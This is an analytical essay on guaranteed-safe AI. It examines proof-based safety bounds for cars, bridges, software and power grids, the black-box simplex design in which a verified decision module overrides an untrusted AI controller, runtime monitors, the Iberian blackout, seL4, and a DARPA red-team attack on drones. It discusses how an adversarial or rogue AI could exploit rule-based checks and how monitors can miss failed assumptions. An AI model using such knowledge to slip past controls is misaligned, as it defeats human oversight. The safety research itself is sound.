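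A sound bound can also forbid useful operation altogether. Suppose a self-driving car must never hit a pedestrian, and the model allows anyone on the pavement to step out at any moment. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so at *v* metres per second it needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/16 metres to stop. Let *T* be the time in seconds that the nearest pedestrians would need to get into the car's path. In that time the car can travel *vT* metres, so (ignoring its length) it can pass anyone closer than that. Everyone further ahead is safe only if the car can stop within *vT* metres, so *v* can be at most 16(*T* − 0.5). If *T* is half a second or less, the car isn't allowed to move at all.

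If pedestrians are a second away from the car's path, the limit is 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres an hour. At three quarters of a second it is about 14 kilometres an hour. At half a second it is zero, so the car can't use the street, even though the proof is valid. The designer can make the car useful again by assuming that pedestrians don't step out without warning, but the guarantee then fails whenever someone does.

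### Rules that assume good faith

Omohundro has pointed to bridges as evidence that engineers can already be justifiably confident in physical systems. Engineers have equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and bridge failures are rare enough to make the news. He suggested that an AI could design a bridge and supply a machine-checkable proof that the design follows every rule, so nobody would need to trust the AI.

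A critic answered that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow all the rules and still make it collapse. The rules work for builders who want the bridge to stand, but they weren't written to stop someone who looks for every weakness they allow. This is a good objection, because the proof would show only that the design follows the rules. Whether such a design is safe also depends on the designer's intentions, which are in doubt when the designer is an untrusted AI. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't hold up against powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attacker.

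That would mean using a model of the structure to prove that the bridge can carry its loads, not merely that it follows the rule book. But the model has to cover the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that an AI may propose a design so original that the checking tool can't analyse it, such as an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ. One remedy is to limit the AI to familiar types of bridge, for which engineers know how far to trust the model. This loses some originality but limits the range of designs the AI can produce.

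Software has a similar problem, even though it has no unknown materials. A programmer who supports code that carries its own proofs imagined a program that sends a series of innocent requests to someone else's server, which runs an old version of MySQL, a common database system. The requests happen to trigger a fault that nobody has discovered. It is unclear how anyone could specify in advance that the program must not do this.

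One can prove that a program resists attack by considering every input it might receive, because the program is available to study. To prove that it never harms another system, one also needs to know how that system responds, and nobody has the code of every server on the internet. Banning all network connections would be sound but would make many programs useless. A better option is to allow connections only to servers whose behaviour someone has verified. The list of outputs is then short, and a proof can rule out the harm.

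### A car in mixed traffic

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, AI safety researcher David Manheim aims to show that proofs can be useful in the physical world, among people. He doesn't argue that guaranteed safe AI solves AI safety in general, and he admits that he picked a largely solved problem to make his case.

His design starts with a kernel, the core of an operating system, that engineers have proved free of certain faults such as buffer overflows and deadlocks. The next layer is sensors with known failure rates, built-in error detection and redundancy. The driving rules come from a formal system called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which defines what a car must do to avoid causing an accident. An unsafe neural network can do the driving, because simple, provably safe code blocks any output that would break the rules.

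The resulting guarantee is that the car won't cause a crash as long as its sensors are right and others obey the law. After publishing the post, Manheim added the conditions that no pedestrian jumps out away from a crossing and that nothing like a meteor or a lightning strike hits the car. He also changed a claim about the accidents such cars "have" to one about the accidents they "cause". These corrections are reasonable, but they show how hard it is to list the inputs from an open road. They also make clear that the guarantee is about whether the car is responsible for a crash. Manheim defends this by arguing that even a safe human driver can't prevent someone else from crashing into them. That's a fair standard for assigning blame, but it doesn't guarantee that pedestrians won't be hit.

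The assumption about sensors is more doubtful. Manheim considers estimating engineering reliability a solved problem, at least when nobody is attacking the system. This is plausible for a camera that stops working, but much less so for a neural network that misinterprets the images from a working camera.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and in the last 2.6 seconds went from "bicycle" to "unknown" and back to "bicycle". Because the label kept changing, the software never worked out where she was going. The sensors hadn't failed in the ordinary sense, since they detected her for more than five seconds, but code that checked the car's actions would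 have relied on data that misidentified her. Developers have since improved how they combine sensor data, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to provide assurance for the newer methods either.

Redundancy helps less than it seems to. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses will fail together only once in 100 million if their failures are independent. But Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish independence, since some scenes are hard for every system to interpret. They trust guards that don't use AI more, such as radar connected to an emergency brake. These guards are crude and may brake abruptly or for no reason. Tests by the American Automobile Association also found that existing systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

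Their most promising suggestion is to divide driving into smaller situations, such as heavy traffic and open highway, and build a simple guard for each. A separate detector would recognize the situation and select the right guard. They think the detector could conceivably work without AI, but this is a research proposal, and the detector would itself need strong assurance.

Attackers are also a problem for Manheim's design. Researchers have shown that small stickers can make a perception system misread a traffic sign. Manheim answers that nobody blames a human driver when a vandal removes a stop sign, and that the law can already punish the vandal. This answer works for vandals, but the threat of prison won't deter a rogue AI, which is one of the main reasons people want such proofs. He accepts that guarantees like his wouldn't stop a strongly superhuman AI from finding devious exceptions.

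### Why a narrow task may not be bounded

It is difficult to guarantee what happens after someone reads a chatbot's output, even though its interface, text in and text out, is simpler than a car's. The reader may act on the text, post it or misunderstand it, and no instrument measures what they believed beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can work out the hazards of an AI system built for a specific function from that function and where people will use it. For a general-purpose language model, engineers would have to consider every function and every place.

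A commenter on Ammann's post nevertheless sketched a sound bound for human psychology. It assumes that an adversary can't psychologically harm anyone with fewer than *N* bits of information. The AI would give only yes-or-no answers and cut each person off before they had received *N* of them. The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*. A paragraph of ordinary text carries hundreds of bits, so any cautious value would make conversation impossible. Refusing to answer is a safe fallback for most questions, but the chatbot would need a reliable way to tell when to refuse.

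The same language model can work in a bounded domain if its text goes to a checker instead of a person. For example, it might turn a description of a computer system into a formal model that a verification tool analyses.

"Narrow" and "bounded" therefore mean different things. Driving is a narrow task but not a bounded one, because it takes place in an open world full of strangers. A proof checker is bounded even though it can be used in mathematics, chip design and railway signalling, because it receives only a formal statement and a proposed proof, and it only accepts or rejects the proof. Its guarantee covers the logic, so someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is the right one for the railway.

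Engineers can also bound a task by changing its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own track or on rails, where it wouldn't need sophisticated AI to perceive other traffic. They describe an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. Conventional navigation can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and conventional guidance can turn it back, whatever task the AI is performing. The table compares two bounded cases, the proof checker and the confined aircraft, with the harder cases.

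| Case | Known dynamics | Measurable state | Harms as forbidden states | Listed inputs and outputs | Stated adversary | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes | Yes: accepting an invalid proof | Yes | Yes: anyone who submits a proof | Yes: reject |
| Aircraft confined to a block of airspace | Yes | Yes, with conventional navigation | Yes, if leaving the airspace is the only harm | Yes, for the guard | Only if engineers add one, such as someone who fakes navigation signals | Yes: conventional guidance |
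| Bridge that follows every design rule | For familiar designs | Mostly | Yes: collapse | No: the rules allow unfamiliar designs | No: the rules assume an honest builder | Closure, if there is warning |
| Program that contacts unknown servers | For the program only | For the program only | No: the fault is unknown | No | Not for attacks on other servers | Yes: disconnect |
| Self-driving car in mixed traffic | For the car; other road users only by assumption | Not reliably, because perception uses AI | Partly: collisions, but not every obstruction | No | Mostly left to the law | Partly: braking can be crude or too late |
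| Chatbot | No | No | No | Text only, not its effects | No | Refusal, but with no reliable trigger |

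## Controlling a power grid within proven limits

A power grid comes much closer to meeting the six conditions than a car in traffic does, and it is a favourite example among advocates of provable safety. Engineers have had good mathematical models of grids for decades. Operators measure frequency and voltage continuously and can express the main harms as numbers leaving a set range.

Operators also have a practical reason to want AI, since they will have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) argue in *GradMAP* that a central computer can't plan for so many devices, because the calculation gets too large and the messages take too long. The International Energy Agency estimates that using such devices flexibly could save $270 billion in network upgrades worldwide by 2040, according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project page from PSAL, a power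 systems lab at Oxford. So there is demand for learned controllers that nobody can fully analyse, provided something stops them from doing damage.

### The black-box simplex design

Ammann suggests a design called black-box simplex. It descends from the Simplex architecture, which was already 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adapted it to systems with many components. In the original, a powerful but unproven advanced controller normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to a backup controller if the advanced one might soon cause an accident. Engineers must prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe, which is difficult for systems with complicated dynamics.

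The design relies on the recoverable set, the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. Each check only has to show that the advanced controller's next command keeps the system in this set, so nobody has to prove that the controller will behave well for the next year. As Ammann describes it, the check has to look only about two steps ahead, and the backup takes over immediately if those steps might take the system out of the set. This is her main answer to the complaint that guarantees will only ever cover short periods.

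Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, worked out a version in which even the backup controller can be faulty. Applied to a grid, it would repeat the following cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as reducing the output of a group of batteries by 20 megawatts.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and then steers the grid to safety.
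3. The decision module uses a model of the grid to check the plan. It accepts the plan only if the grid would stay within its limits at every step, whatever disturbances the model allows, and would remain there if the last command continued forever.
4. If the plan passes, the decision module stores it in place of the previous plan. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the previous plan.
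5. The decision module sends the grid the first command of the stored plan and removes that command from the plan.

The proof of safety is a short induction. The decision module starts with a plan that is safe forever and replaces it only with another such plan. After the grid carries out one command, the rest of the plan is still safe from the new state. The grid therefore never leaves its limits, no matter what either controller proposes. The engineers only have to trust the decision module, its model of the grid and the first plan.

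A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, giving conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full control. The controller must propose only recoverable commands, the backup must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. Real components will not fully meet these conditions, so the system will sometimes override a harmless command.

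Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on robots and on a model of F-16 aircraft, but not on a grid. When neural networks flew the aircraft directly, two collided. With black-box simplex around the networks, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart. An aircraft can fall back on flying in circles until a human intervenes, and a car can pull over. A command that a grid can repeat forever is harder to find. Batteries can make up for a failed power station only until they are empty, so a safe plan also has to include the power stations that will take over from the batteries.

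The design also needs an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this a heavy burden, because conventional control theory also requires one. That is reasonable for an aircraft, but for a grid with millions of devices that belong to other people, the model is likely to be the hardest part.

### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real grid. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), which is tied to the speed of the generators. When customers use more power than the power stations produce, the spinning machines make up the difference from their energy of motion and slow down. The frequency *f* then changes at the rate

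d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ · Δ*P* / (2*H*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency of 50 Hz, and Δ*P* is generation minus consumption as a share of the system's rated power. *H* measures inertia as the number of seconds the energy in the spinning machines could supply the rated power, which is 4 in this example. If the imbalance never exceeds 5%, the frequency can fall by at most 50 × 0.05 / 8 = 0.3125 Hz per second.

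Suppose the safety specification requires the frequency to stay above 49.5 Hz, and the backup controller can restore the balance half a second after it takes over. The frequency can fall by 0.15625 Hz in that time, so the recoverable set is all frequencies above 49.65625 Hz. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the frequency can fall by another 0.03125 Hz between checks. The advanced controller may therefore act only above 49.6875 Hz. If a large power station fails when the frequency is just above this limit, the frequency will still be just inside the recoverable set at the next check, and the backup controller will stop the fall just above 49.5 Hz.

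This argument works for any advanced controller, however strange its decisions, but the 5% has to include the imbalance the controller itself can cause. If faults elsewhere can cause an imbalance of 3%, the controller's commands may add at most 2%. The designer could ensure this by limiting how much power the AI can switch.

If the imbalance reaches 10%, the frequency falls by 0.625 Hz per second, and under the same rule it can drop to 49.3125 Hz before the backup restores the balance. The proof is still valid, but its assumption is false, so the guarantee no longer holds. Halving the inertia to 2 seconds has the same effect. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronics and have no spinning mass, so the inertia of a modern grid depends partly on the weather.

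The designer could assume a larger imbalance. With 10%, the advanced controller would have to hand over at 49.875 Hz. With about 13.3%, the handover threshold would rise to 50 Hz, and the controller would lose control whenever the frequency was even slightly below normal. A very cautious assumption therefore makes the AI almost useless, as it did for the car that must never hit a pedestrian.

### What researchers have built

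SAGEflex is the ARIA-funded Oxford project on coordinating these devices. When the university announced it, the team planned to write safety specifications, build test problems and create a software platform meant to run ARIA's gatekeeper workflow.

GradMAP is one of the two key outputs that PSAL Oxford lists. Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test network, each with a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. Each home had its own small neural network, which made decisions from eight local measurements, such as electricity price and voltage. The neural networks didn't communicate with each other.

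During training, a physical model calculates the voltages across the network and how much each home's actions contribute to any violation of the limits. The training procedure penalizes violations and increases the penalty for as long as they continue. Training took 15 minutes on a single workstation processor. The researchers trained on a year of data and tested on the following January. In that test, the homes' costs were about 12% lower than under a simple fixed policy.

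The network's voltage is supposed to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its normal value. On one test day, home controllers trained without the voltage penalty pushed it up to 1.0862, while those trained with the penalty pushed it to 1.0595. The penalty reduced the worst violation by about three quarters and raised that day's costs by about 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724, but the voltage still exceeded the limit. Zhou and colleagues don't prove that the voltage will stay within any range, and all their results come from simulations. The simulation always stops batteries from charging beyond full, but nothing comparable enforces the voltage limit on the shared network.

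Adding black-box simplex to GradMAP would be difficult because a decision module needs data on the state of the network to check a plan, whereas GradMAP's main attraction is that the homes don't need to communicate. A separate decision module in each home could check plans against the worst case for every other home, but it would then block many harmless actions. A single module for the whole neighbourhood could intervene only when the voltage gets close to a limit. This seems more practical, but it needs measurements, communication and a backup that acts quickly enough.

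PSAL Oxford's other key output demonstrates that data centres could help stabilize the grid's frequency by using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to limit their processors' power. This is a more natural setting for the frequency example, but neither listed output is a working gatekeeper. ARIA has since cancelled the funding round that might have turned projects like SAGEflex into products.

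Researchers have come closest to the simplex idea in microgrids, which are small local grids. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022) proved that a backup controller is safe and let an unproven neural network run the microgrid in normal operation. Their proof uses a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the microgrid. The number is negative in the permitted starting states and positive in the forbidden ones, and the proof shows that it can't rise above zero while the backup is in control. They used the same function to calculate when the decision module has to switch to the backup. They report that the system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network. The proof covers an electrical system with an untrusted AI in it, but it holds relative to a model and for a much smaller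 system than a national grid.

Some later work replaces the hand-made certificate with a neural network. This learned certificate needs verification too, because an error in it could let the controller leave the safe region. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks such a certificate while the system is running.

The survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) includes work by Haider and colleagues (2025), who trained a system to choose which connections in a local network to use and how much each generator should produce. It provides a different kind of guarantee, a certificate that the result satisfies the safety-critical constraints. Their method deals with the steady state, meaning the flows after the network has settled, so it is useful for planning but doesn't cover the seconds after a fault.

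Other researchers rely on tests. The learned controller in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) can't measure the grid's internal state directly and estimates it from the power entering and leaving at each connection point. It broke the constraints in 0.05% of test cases, or one in 2,000, and the largest voltage deviation was 0.4% of the normal value. This is a good result for a controller with so little information. Still, if each case were a quarter of an hour of operation, a violation would occur about every three weeks. A small violation may do no harm, but the test doesn't support a claim that violations never happen.

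Like the self-driving car's million clean miles, a test with no violations would be weak evidence about rare disasters. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* without one, if engineers know nothing else about it. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support the failure rate required of commercial aircraft. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, the same *n*-hour test can support expecting about 10*n* more hours without a failure. A partial proof that justifies such confidence can therefore make tests much more informative.

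Learned controllers also still have trouble with the basic task. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) created the first shared set of test problems for teams of learning agents that reroute power and adjust generators. They found that current methods struggle when the agents have to coordinate with partial information and respect hard physical limits. Proven guards would limit the damage from bad commands, but they can't make a poor controller good at running the grid.

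### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the worst blackout on the European grid in more than 20 years. The blackout is a useful test of whether engineers can list the ways a well-understood grid might fail. It isn't evidence about learned controllers, because none of the main causes that investigators identified was an AI system.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes a failure that began with voltage. Frequency depends on the balance of power across a whole connected grid, but voltage can differ from place to place. Voltage depends strongly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage, and generators or large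 coils called shunt reactors can absorb the surplus.

That morning, operators had successfully damped oscillations in the grid, but their measures also reduced the flow of power on transmission lines, which raised the voltage. The cascade then took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
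| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. Overvoltage protection is meant to prevent equipment damage, but here it made the grid's problem worse. This could have happened even if every generator's protection had been proven to work as designed.

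A proof about frequency would not have covered this failure. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, found a noticeable frequency change of only about 0.05 Hz at 12:30. In the example, the advanced controller keeps control until the frequency has fallen by more than six times as much, so the decision module would probably have left it in charge while the voltage rose dangerously. Once so many generators disconnected, the imbalance would have exceeded the assumed limit, and the frequency guarantee would no longer have held.

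The backup would probably have been wrong too. Spain and Portugal have automatic systems that disconnect customers when the frequency falls. These systems activated, but ENTSO-E concluded that they couldn't stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. So an action that is safe in a model that includes only frequency can be harmful in a real grid.

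Operators already had a check that resembles a guarantee. A grid is "N-1 secure" if it can lose any single component, such as a line or a power station, and stay within its limits. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the operators' calculations showed that the grid met this standard throughout the morning. The calculations may have been correct, but the standard doesn't cover a chain of disconnections, each causing the next. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes this as the first blackout in continental Europe to which such a cascade, with rising voltage, contributed, so an engineer who had listed only failures with a precedent would have missed it.

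The physics of voltage was known, but a proof that could have prevented the blackout would also have needed a model of how the equipment really behaved. Many renewable generators absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional generators didn't follow their voltage-control requirements, and many protection settings differed from the rules or from what the system needed. Small solar installations on houses also disconnected, and investigators could only estimate how many.

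A sound model would have had to account for generators disconnecting too early, rather than assume that everyone followed the rules, and there was little margin for such disconnections. Spain permitted up to 435 kilovolts on its main 400-kilovolt network, while Portugal's limit was 420. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the voltage at one early disconnection as 435.4 kilovolts, though this reading may already include the effect of the lost generation.

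With cautious assumptions about disconnections, the verifier might well have been unable to prove that the grid was safe that morning. The failed proof could have led operators to lower the voltage or prepare more equipment hours earlier. Formal methods could therefore still be useful for grids, but the blackout shows that most of the benefit would have come from asking how generators really behave, which engineers could have done without a proof.

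The backup was also too slow. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to connect the reactors manually and didn't have time. A proof that relied on those reactors would have had to account for a realistic delay, just as the frequency example relies on a backup that works within half a second.

The blackout started an argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report in Euronews that the government and some experts rejected the claim that renewables had exposed the grid to a blackout. The panel found several interacting causes and wrote that the remedies are already technically feasible. They include better voltage control and monitoring, and defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes. Formal verification could help check the new controls, but the panel's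 findings suggest that much of the necessary work is conventional engineering and enforcing the rules.

### Why monitor a system with a guarantee?

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that Ammann's plan to monitor the system while it runs was an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" He has a point about the word "guarantee", since people who hear that an AI is "guaranteed safe" probably won't expect it to need monitoring in case the guarantee is wrong.

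The frequency proof guarantees that the grid stays above 49.5 Hz as long as the imbalance is at most 5%, the inertia is at least 4 seconds and the backup works in time. A monitor checks whether these conditions still hold, so it is useful even to someone who is certain that the proof is correct.

Suppose the frequency is 50 Hz when a fault suddenly causes an imbalance of 10%. By the next check, 0.1 seconds later, it has fallen by 0.0625 Hz, twice as much as the model allows. A monitor detects this and immediately activates the backup. If the backup can make up for the larger shortfall within the same half second, the frequency stops falling at 49.625 Hz. Without the monitor, the advanced controller keeps control until the frequency reaches 49.6875 Hz, and it then falls to 49.375 Hz, below the limit.

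The monitor can also be too late. If the frequency is 49.8 Hz when the same fault occurs, it drops to 49.425 Hz even if the monitor responds immediately. To guarantee safety after a 10% fault, the engineer would have to return to the stricter handover at 49.875 Hz. The monitor therefore gives some protection when an assumption fails, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

The monitor also has to measure the right quantities. A frequency monitor wouldn't have detected the rising voltage in Spain, and a voltage monitor would have helped only if a person or an automatic system could have connected the reactors in time. Bloomfield and Rushby write that assumptions about the environment are often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering a system. An assumption about how fast the frequency falls is easy to monitor, but an assumption about the voltage at which thousands of privately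 owned generators will disconnect only becomes visible when it fails. Operators would have to test those generators beforehand, or design the grid so that its safety doesn't depend on them.

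## Verified software

A program is much easier to describe than a power grid. Its code is already a formal text, and the rules of the programming language determine what it does with each input. Nobody has to guess its behaviour the way investigators had to guess how many solar panels disconnected in Spain. Verified software is therefore the most mature part of provable safety, and ARIA is also starting there. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers finished their main proof in 2009.

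### What the seL4 proofs cover

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, point out that nothing can protect a computer from faults in its kernel, so any bug there can do arbitrary damage. A microkernel keeps the kernel as small as possible and leaves everything else, such as running the network card, to ordinary programs. On the paper's microkernel, seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that grants that right.

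The central proof is of functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. An abstract specification describes what each operation does, a more detailed specification describes how, and the C code carries it out. The developers proved that each lower layer can do only what the layer above it allows, so the abstract specification is a sound overapproximation of the code. On some processors, an automatic tool extends the proof down to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

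The developers also proved three security properties. Without permission, a program on seL4 can't change another program's data, interfere with its access to resources or obtain its confidential information. Proving the first property on the abstract specification took 7.4 person-months, and Klein and colleagues estimate that working directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

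Secrecy was harder to prove because a specification that leaves choices open can permit leaks. If it lets an operation return either 0 or 1 without saying which, code can obey it while leaking one bit of somebody's password. The developers had to remove such choices from the specification and update the earlier proofs to match. The work on secrecy took 40.7 person-months in all.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside the proofs. The main assumptions are:

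- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, as many network cards can, don't overwrite the kernel.
- Secrets can leak only through channels that are in the model.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. A program can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes, and the proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing. Some versions of seL4, including the one for several processor cores, also have no proof.

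The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's account of its own product, but the comparison is more persuasive than the zero alone, because verified and unverified code come from the same team and run on the same machines. (Some of the unverified code deals directly with hardware and may simply be harder to get right.)

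### How much work it took

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 8,700 lines of C in the original kernel and had verified 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of those 20.5 went into reusable tools and methods, so Klein and colleagues expected that a team could build and prove a new kernel in eight person-years. They put the cost at $362 per line of code, or $127 for the repeat. That is more than ordinary programming costs, but less than the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for earning a high security certificate by other methods, which gave weaker assurance.

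The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code that other methods had missed. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had found 16 before the main verification work began. Many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many of these easy mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

### An attack on a helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tried these methods on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It hired a red team of professional hackers to attack a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter before and after researchers rebuilt the aircraft's software.

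The first attacks were easy. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the hackers used the quadcopter's Wi-Fi to get into the part of the computer that ran the camera. A flaw in its memory protection let them replace the encryption keys with their own, and they then flew the drone from their own ground station. They attacked the Little Bird helicopter through a USB port, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to such attacks.

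The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code with formal methods and divided its main computer into partitions that could affect each other only in permitted ways. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to Little Bird, whose software the researchers weren't allowed to see. This suggests that the methods don't depend entirely on the few people who invented them.

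The red team had six weeks to break into the new helicopter and failed. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the agency then gave the hackers access to the partition that controlled the camera. They could disrupt the camera but could not get out of the partition, even when the team repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board. The partitions kept attackers away from the flight controls, but anyone who relied on the video to decide where to fly would still have been at risk.

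HACMS showed that a camera full of bugs need not endanger the helicopter. Ammann claimed more than the programme showed when writing in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that it established the feasibility of eliminating "all exploitable bugs". A fifth of the quadcopter's code was left unchanged, and six weeks without a successful attack is a test result. Like a self-driving car's million miles without an accident, it doesn't rule out a later failure. The evidence for the partitions is stronger than the evidence for the whole aircraft because it includes a proof as well as a test.

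### Where verified systems still fail

If proofs work, the remaining bugs should be in the parts that nobody proved. To check this, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Washington spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never.

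"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in such systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, though they looked for protocol bugs in particular and found many in comparable systems without proofs.

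A bug in Verdi shows how a false assumption can make a verified system fail. The server stored values under names that its users chose, and the shim layer sent each request as a line of text. A user could choose a name that contained a line break followed by a second request. The server also carried out the hidden request, and from then on it answered other requests with the wrong values. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the verified code would receive exactly the requests that users had sent.

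Chapar's designers assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data. In IronFleet, a badly timed interruption could make the verification tool accept an incorrect program. That kind of bug is the most worrying because it casts doubt on every proof the tool has checked.

Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalizing from three research prototypes, but their results are encouraging in one respect. The faulty interface code usually amounted to only a few hundred lines, a tiny share of everything the proofs assumed to be correct, and a testing tool that focused on it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This is a good argument for combining proofs with tests, as Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

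### Did AI help come too late?

Dickson expects AI to get better at finding proofs, but not to help much with modelling and specification until it is superintelligent, by which time it would be too late. He reasons that human-level AI would be like having more human experts, and that experts have already spent millions of hours on problems like modelling biology without getting close to what a proof would need.

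Cheap experts would be more valuable than this argument implies. The seL4 correctness proof took about 20 person-years, or about a week for a thousand people if they could divide the work perfectly. They couldn't, but even finishing such a project in one year instead of four would change which software is worth verifying. Omohundro replied to Dickson differently, arguing that people don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. That is true of software but much less true of human bodies.

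The best evidence on AI and software proofs comes from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*. "Vericoding" is their word for the approach Tegmark now promotes, in which an AI writes both the program and its proof. They gave nine language models thousands of specifications in three languages. Each model usually had five attempts at a specification and received the proof checker's error messages after a failure.

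| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust, checked with a tool called Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark, a co-author, gave the right-hand figures in his talk *Provably Safe AI* without mentioning that they combine nine models. The combined figures are a fair measure of what a user can get by paying to run all nine, because the proof checker rejects wrong answers. In most fields they would be misleading, because a user with nine different answers wouldn't know which one was right.

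The differences between the languages are partly accidental. Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically and treats numbers as mathematical integers, whereas a proof about Rust has to account for numbers that grow too large for the memory allotted to them. Bursuc and colleagues suspect the models did badly in Lean because their training in it was mostly on pure mathematics. Arithmetic with very large numbers, which much of cryptography needs, was especially hard. Together, the nine models solved 48% of those tasks in Dafny, but only 13% in Lean and 5% in Rust.

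These results are from September 2025, and the best models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models would very probably do better. On an older test, DafnyBench, the best single model's score had risen quickly, from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a little over a year later, which means failures fell by about two thirds. Tegmark quotes 96%, but that figure again combines several models.

DafnyBench is also an easier task because the model receives a finished program and its specification, and only has to restore the missing hints that help the checker complete the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that discusses the same experiments, notes that the benchmark doesn't fully cover repairing a faulty specification or building proofs inside a large existing project.

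Size is the other limitation. Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models failed more often as their programs got longer. seL4 is nearly 9,000 lines long, and its parts depend heavily on one another. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that tried to prove a theorem from the seL4 project. Both identified the theorem's source, but neither could correctly use a proof command standard in that project. To address this, the paper uses a specially trained model to suggest each proof step and a conventional program to repair the mistakes.

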